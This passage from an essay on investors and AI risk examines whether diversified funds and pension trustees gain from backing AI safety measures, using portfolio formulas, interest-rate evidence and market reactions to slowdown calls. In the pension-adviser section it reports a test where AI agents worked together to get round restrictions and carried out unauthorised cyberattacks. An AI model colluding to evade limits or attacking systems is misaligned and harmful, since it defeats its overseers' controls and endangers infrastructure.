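A large manager also runs funds with opposing interests. If a technology fund had 60% of its money in AI companies, the measure in the example would have to cut the probability of a disaster by 50 percentage points to be worthwhile for that fund, ignoring the companies' own losses. A manager that supported the measure for its broad index funds could be acting against the technology fund's investors. Tallarita found a similar conflict among index funds that own Exxon. Condon points out that a pension fund with a single pool of assets avoids this problem, which makes public pension funds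 better candidates for universal ownership than BlackRock or Vanguard.

Directors might object that they must serve their own company and not its shareholders' other investments. Courts generally give directors a lot of discretion, and Gordon (2023) argues that courts already let them favour one group of owners. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash for oil exploration. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the dividends because all the subsidiary's shareholders received their share. Gordon suggests that if directors can accommodate a controlling shareholder in this way, they can also accommodate diversified shareholders.

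That argument would help directors defend a precaution but would not require them to take one. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, questions whether diversified investors would gain from this kind of stewardship, given the practical obstacles and the other tools they have.

#### Unknown probabilities and faster growth

To apply the formula, a fund must estimate how much a measure would reduce the danger, which is harder than estimating the danger. Suppose outside testing would prevent a quarter of AI disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 10%, testing cuts it by 2.5 points, and a fund with 4% in the developer should support testing even if it costs the developer a tenth of its value. If the chance is 2%, testing cuts it by only 0.5 points, and the fund should oppose it at that cost. Serious people hold both estimates, and there is no track record of AI disasters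 to help a fund choose between them. A fund can be more confident about supporting measures that cost the developer very little.

The fund's members may also want AI to advance quickly. If a delay reduced the value of the other 96% of the portfolio by 1% by holding back productivity, the measure would have to cut the probability of disaster by about 4.7 percentage points instead of 1.4. A retired member might accept more danger in return for earlier medical treatments, while a younger one might want a slowdown to protect a job. Gordon acknowledges that savers have interests beyond their portfolios, which a calculation based on share prices leaves out.

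Tallarita's main fear is that confidence in index funds will weaken support for regulation. But universal owners can support regulation themselves by lobbying for rules that bind every developer. The briefing summarised by Altiorem encourages investors to respond to government consultations on AI and to join coalitions working on policy. A binding rule would solve the free-rider problem among the labs and would also cover private and founder-controlled companies. However, investors with large AI holdings would still have a financial reason to oppose an expensive rule.

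### Extinction does not fit the formula

No share, bond or insurance policy pays anyone after human extinction. An investor who correctly predicts that a bank will fail can profit by betting against its shares, but nobody could collect on a similar bet about extinction. Traders who fear extinction therefore have less reason to push prices towards their own estimates of the risk.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that the fear should still show up in interest rates. People who may not live to spend their savings will save less, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to make them much richer will also save less, because they will need the money less. In simple terms:

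**real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + a multiple of expected growth**

Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in 2023, when long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or kill everyone in the next few decades. Data from many countries supported the part of the argument about growth, since real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, but there are no past cases of human extinction to study.

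Interest rates are an imprecise measure of investors' fear of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is roughly 1% a year, so it would raise the ten-year rate by about one percentage point. Rates can move that much for ordinary reasons. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reports that in September 2026 investors faced rising oil prices, persistent inflation and a possible Federal Reserve rate increase. A rise in rates at such a time would be weak evidence that investors feared AI.

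Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea differently in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the same theory, this means that investors expected slower growth or thought that extreme outcomes, including extinction, had become less likely. Anyone who saw each new model as a step towards catastrophe might have expected yields to rise. The evidence is limited because there were few releases to study and other news affected bonds in the same weeks.

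Investors may also have given extinction little thought, and the few who take it seriously cannot borrow enough to move the market for government bonds. Chow and colleagues reply that a worried investor could still profit by betting on higher interest rates, provided that other investors became worried too while there was still time to spend the profits. That is possible, but the profit would depend on other investors' fears rather than on extinction itself.

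Even if all investors feared extinction, shares in the company creating the risk might not fall more than other shares. A careless lab and a supermarket would both pay their shareholders nothing after an extinction, so the fear would reduce the value of both and give the lab no particular reason to become safer.

Trustees whose duty is about returns can easily overlook the risk of extinction, because they usually compare their fund with an index, and extinction would reduce both to zero. Trustees who consider only futures in which people are alive to draw their pensions will place no value on preventing extinction.

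They could instead count extinction as a loss of the whole fund. The safety measure in the example would then be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points for a fund with 4% in the developer, or 3 percentage points for a fund with 30% in AI. This calculation still treats the death of every member as no worse than the loss of their pensions.

The argument supports voting for precautions more than selling shares, since only a precaution could keep members alive to receive their pensions. Trustees could reasonably call that a financial benefit. A judge who agreed with the one in the American Airlines case might still object if the precaution reduced the company's profits.

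### How investors reacted to calls for a slowdown

When markets opened on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay, chipmakers' shares fell more than those of the large technology companies that buy their products. Erik Kratz, an investment manager, told Reuters that chipmakers were the most exposed to slower progress in AI. James Humphries, another manager, said the prices of chip and infrastructure shares left "virtually zero margin of error" for a speed limit that the industry imposed on itself.

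The fall was modest compared with earlier gains. The main US indices were still within about 2% of their record highs, and an index of semiconductor companies was up nearly 60% for the year. Bank of America's analysts expected five of the biggest technology companies to invest about $795 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm in Indiana, wanted to see cancelled orders before taking talk of a slowdown seriously.

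Prices may have fallen only slightly because investors doubted that a slowdown would happen, or because they thought it would not cost much. On the same Monday, President Trump called the safety threats "a hoax" and played down the need for regulation, which probably reassured some investors.

Others saw advantages in more caution. Kratz said a credible safety framework could make it easier to finance projects that take many years to pay off. He worried more about governments overreacting than about development slowing.

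A universal owner would have had trouble seeing any benefit in that day's prices. If the calls for a slowdown had cut the chance of a 30% loss by one percentage point, shares outside AI should have risen by about 0.3%. That rise would have been too small to distinguish from the effects of oil prices and interest rates. The losses at chipmakers were much easier to see, so daily market reports are likely to make caution look worse for investors than it is.

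### Would investors remove a chief executive who slowed down?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, believes the heads of the main AI companies want to slow down but cannot do so alone. He thinks competitors would overtake them and investors would immediately remove them (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

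Outside shareholders at most frontier developers do not have the votes to do this, because founders control the company or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. OpenAI's non-profit parent has the right to appoint and remove OpenAI's board.

Investors can still apply pressure without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of moving too slowly, so the episode does not directly test Russell's claim, but it shows that a board's legal power may not be enough if investors and employees oppose its decision. The employees' threat probably mattered more than the investors' objections, since OpenAI could not have continued without its staff.

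A lab that needs money is also vulnerable because investors can simply refuse to fund it, even if they keep its chief executive. Carlson expected that once OpenAI and Anthropic went public, shareholders would be "demanding of them to continue to grow". A lab that slowed down alone might lose customers and then struggle to pay for computing power, whoever was in charge.

No leading lab has yet tested how investors would react to a long slowdown that its rivals did not join. Amodei kept his job, but his plan called for companies and governments to coordinate, and he had not asked Anthropic's investors to accept the cost of slowing down alone. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman supported developing AI more slowly than would otherwise be possible and accepted that safety work had "significant costs", while Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

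Universal owners have less reason than most shareholders to remove a cautious chief executive, because they also own many of the competitors that would gain customers. A hedge fund with a large stake in one developer, or employees whose wealth is mostly in its shares, would lose much more if those customers left. If activist investors attacked the managers of Microsoft or Amazon for delaying a dangerous model, index funds could help by voting for the managers, much as Gordon suggests they might do at a bank. Voting would cost the funds far less than starting their own campaign.

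### What pension advisers recommend

British pension advisers have started to treat AI as a risk to the whole fund. *Recent AI developments*, which the consultancy Hymans Robertson wrote after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, discusses a test in which AI agents worked together to get round restrictions and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It warns that similar failures could affect infrastructure, financial markets and many companies at once.

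Hymans Robertson recommends that trustees set aside time for training on AI, question their fund managers, analyse different scenarios and monitor the risk. It also warns that AI could put a scheme's members out of work or weaken the employer that has to make up any shortfall in the pension fund, dangers that a list of shareholdings would not reveal. A traditional pension scheme that has moved most of its money into bonds might own few AI shares and still depend on an employer whose business AI could destroy.

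Pensions Age's *Investors urged to take 'small but proactive' steps* reports a recommendation that trustees add AI to their risk register as an emerging systemic risk and consider making it a stewardship priority. The Pensions Regulator, which supervises UK workplace pensions, has published guidance on finding "hidden" AI exposure in portfolios, according to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*.

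These steps would help trustees show that they had considered the risk carefully, but most would not change how an AI company behaves. In separate advice, Hymans Robertson criticises "investor-unfriendly governance" at some AI companies and says the companies must address it if AI is to have the effects its supporters predict. It tells pension funds to ask managers how they assess companies' governance. Trustees could make that conversation more useful by asking how the manager would vote on a specific measure, such as outside testing, and whether that answer took account of the rest of the portfolio.

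Investors could also use scenario analysis to distinguish two risks that call for different responses. If AI shares halved because profits disappointed investors, a fund with 30% in them would lose 15%, and it could limit that loss by selling some beforehand. If an AI disaster cut the value of every holding by 30%, moving money from AI companies to supermarkets would not reduce the fund's loss.
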